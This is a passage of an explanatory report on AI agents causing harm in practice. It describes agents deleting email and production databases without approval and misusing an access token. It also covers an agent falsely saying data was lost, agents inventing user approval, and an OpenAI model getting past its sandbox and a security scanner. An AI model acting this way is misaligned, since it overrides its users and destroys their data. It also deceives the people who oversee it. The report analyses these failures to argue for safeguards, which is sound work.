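Anthropic then let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* try both versions. They persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful made the agent act like a friend trying to be nice. The harness could have limited the loss by requiring a person to approve any sale or giveaway below cost, which would have worked even if the agent believed the customer.

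Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes the original idea as an agent running a business with no human input. In practice, people stocked the shelves, approved the purchases and rescued the agent, Claudius, from bad deals. Anthropic writes that the agents still needed a lot of support at the end of the second phase.

### Larger shops

Andon Labs went on to larger businesses. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a San Francisco shop with two human employees. The three-year lease costs $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all, so the starting money wouldn't cover the rent. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) relayed a newspaper's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money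 fast. New shops often lose money under human managers too, and one visit doesn't show how much of the loss was the agent's fault. Andon Labs says its aim is to learn what such an agent can handle, not to make a profit.

Its café in Stockholm provides clearer examples of the agent's errors. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) reports that an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff pointed this out, it suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. A program that calls a missing function produces an error within seconds, but the egg order went through, and the agent received no information about the missing stove until the staff reported it.

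### An inbox and a lost instruction

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, reported in February 2026 that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox. According to her account, quoted by Willison, the volume of email in her real inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

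Yue's screenshots show that between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing and told it to stop three times. It kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

The lost instruction is a plausible cause, but Yue's account doesn't prove it. She hasn't published the summary that replaced the history, which would show whether the instruction was missing. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes another possible cause. Yue had tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but wrote that she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out yet. The extent of the damage is also unclear. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails, while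 other reports describe actual deletions.

A simulation of the case shows that compaction can produce this behavior. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent worked through a mailbox for a scripted user who never approved any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of 100 continuations afterwards. That number fell to 13 when the researchers added the instruction back after compaction.

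The difference between 30 and 13 suggests that the missing instruction caused many of the deletions, but the remaining 13 need another explanation. In some, the agent wrote a statement that resembled the user's approval and then acted on it. In others, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The 100 continuations came from only 20 saved sessions, so they aren't independent tests. The simulation also can't establish what happened in Yue's inbox.

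Losing the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later ones, which it should have received after compaction. The harness may have held Yue's messages until the agent finished its current round of work, or the model may have received them and carried on. The public record doesn't show which happened, but either way the remedy is a stop button that halts the program without relying on the model.

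An agent can also delete too much without losing an instruction. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) describes a user in a hurry who vaguely asks the agent to clean up exported data. The user never specifies what is safe to delete, so even with a better summary, the agent may fill in the missing details itself and delete large parts of the workspace.

A permission check would cover all of these cases. The deletion tool could accept only a list of messages that the user has approved on a separate screen, with the approval stored outside the conversation. The model then couldn't delete anything by forgetting the rule, inventing an approval or misreading a vague request. Moving email to a trash folder for 30 days would also give the user something like version control.

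### Deleted production databases

Coding agents usually work on files under version control, so their mistakes can be undone. That protection doesn't extend to a **production database**, which holds the data that a running service depends on. If an agent with access to the database deletes a customer's record, Git can't restore it.

In the best-known early case, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting programs. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. He reported that he had told the agent to change nothing without permission, and that it then ran a command that wiped the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that the data couldn't be restored, but he recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

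The agent's false claim about recovery could have done more lasting harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it. The deletion did damage only because an agent developing a new application could write to the live database. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones and working on a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything.

A more serious case followed in April 2026. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's production database in a single request. The agent was working in a test environment and had a problem with its login details. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane's team had created the token to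 manage web addresses, but it also permitted deletions. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so the same request deleted them too. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent wrongly assumed that the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it should not have used a token meant for something else. The request would have failed with a token that had narrower permissions, and a separate backup would have limited the harm to an interruption. Crane also published the agent's explanation of which rules it had broken, but this is weak evidence about why it acted, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate.

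| Case | The agent's error | What let the error do damage | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Deleting without approval | Email access with no approval step in the software | Yue reached the computer |
| Lemkin's database | A destructive command during a freeze | Write access to live data during development | Rollback of the database |
| PocketOS | Deleting a volume without checking what it held | A token with too many powers, and backups stored with the data | Recovery by the hosting provider |

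In all three cases, ordinary access rules could have prevented the damage even if the model were no more reliable. They would also have protected against a careless employee. Such rules matter more with agents because agents work quickly and may look for a way around an obstacle when a person would ask. Rahman and colleagues found destructive actions even in benchmark runs that passed, so a record of successful jobs isn't a good reason to relax the rules.

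These accounts come mainly from the people who lost data, who had themselves granted the agents access. Independent investigators haven't examined complete logs of any of the three incidents. The basic facts are reasonably secure because Replit and Railway both responded publicly, but the order of events within each run is less certain.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes a model that often didn't stop when it met an access rule. Such rules are written on the assumption that an agent will stop. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Staff used it internally under monitoring, but OpenAI paused that use after the model acted outside its instructions in ways that the company's tests hadn't revealed.

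In one case the model was working on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which asked participants to submit results to a public code repository. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent about an hour finding a way past the block and then published the result. Earlier models had given up when blocked.

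OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite the method. The publication was relatively harmless because the method was a real improvement, but no rollback could reverse it, and the model could have published something confidential in the same way.

In another case, the model looked for other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked it, but it found a way around. It wrote that it was doing this, both to the user and in its reasoning. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so checking one action at a time would not have revealed the purpose of the sequence.

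OpenAI made several changes before restoring limited access. It built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session until the user reviews it. OpenAI had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it trained the model to retain them better. In replays of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

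The evidence for these safeguards is thin. OpenAI gives no counts, the set of replays was small, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behavior. Some of the "low severity" actions also look minor only because they failed. One command, on a machine where the agent was having trouble, would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop, but it timed out before it ran.

OpenAI doesn't report whether the model forgot that it should use only Slack or remembered both instructions and gave priority to the wrong one. Better memory for instructions would help in the first case but less in the second. Kirgis and colleagues' first two agents had almost the opposite weakness, since they gave up on good ideas too early. Training agents to persist could fix that, but without effective limits it could also make the behavior OpenAI describes more common.

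OpenAI's agents were also responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

### How long agents run and how often people step in

Most use of agents involves much shorter runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured turns in Claude Code, where a turn covers everything the agent does between a user's request and the point where it stops. The Claude Agent SDK defines a turn more narrowly. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Runs of many hours were therefore a tiny part of ordinary use at that time, though newer models have probably made them more common.

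Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking every action. This is sensible for coding, where Git can undo the last few minutes of work, but it would have been a poor way to supervise the PocketOS agent, because the deletion took only one request.

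A fall in intervention rates is hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean either that agents had become more reliable or that people had stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Together, these figures suggest real improvement.

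Success rates can also include tasks that people helped complete. In OpenAI's figures for its own research work, described earlier, agents succeeded on 35% of tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, but more than half of the successful tasks of this length needed human intervention. If that share applies to the same tasks, agents completed fewer than 18% of them unaided. The 35% rate is relevant to a researcher who plans to check in during the afternoon, but someone leaving the agent to work overnight should expect the lower rate.

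### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

Public incident reports don't show how often agents delete production data, because they include neither the number of agents that had the chance to nor the number that did. Most people whose agents finish a job normally don't report it. Companies that lose data have good reasons to keep quiet, and some failures go unnoticed.

Agents could delete important data at very different rates and leave the same number of public reports. Suppose they do a million jobs a year with access to live data, and delete something important in one job in 10,000. That makes 100 deletions, and if 5% of the owners publish an account, the public learns of five. If the deletion rate were ten times higher, at one job in 1,000, but only 0.5% of the owners published, the public would still learn of five.

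An increase in reports is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Agents may be getting worse, more people may be using them, or journalists may have taken more interest after the first few cases. Famous cases are also unrepresentative because they are selected for being newsworthy. The press will cover the director of alignment at a large AI company losing control of her inbox, but the same thing happening to an accountant might go unreported.

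Usage data solves part of this problem, because a company such as Anthropic can count all the sessions on its service. It still can't count failures that nobody noticed. A turn may run uninterrupted because it went well, or because the user wasn't watching.

A company could usefully estimate how often its agents cause serious damage by having people check what the agents changed in a random sample of finished runs. If reviewers found no serious damage in 300 runs, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. That might be enough for drafting documents. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 destroys something, they would need about 30,000 runs without such a case, all with the same kind of access. Few companies could check that many by hand, so they need access rules and backups that protect against rare, irreversible damage even when they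 don't know how often it occurs.
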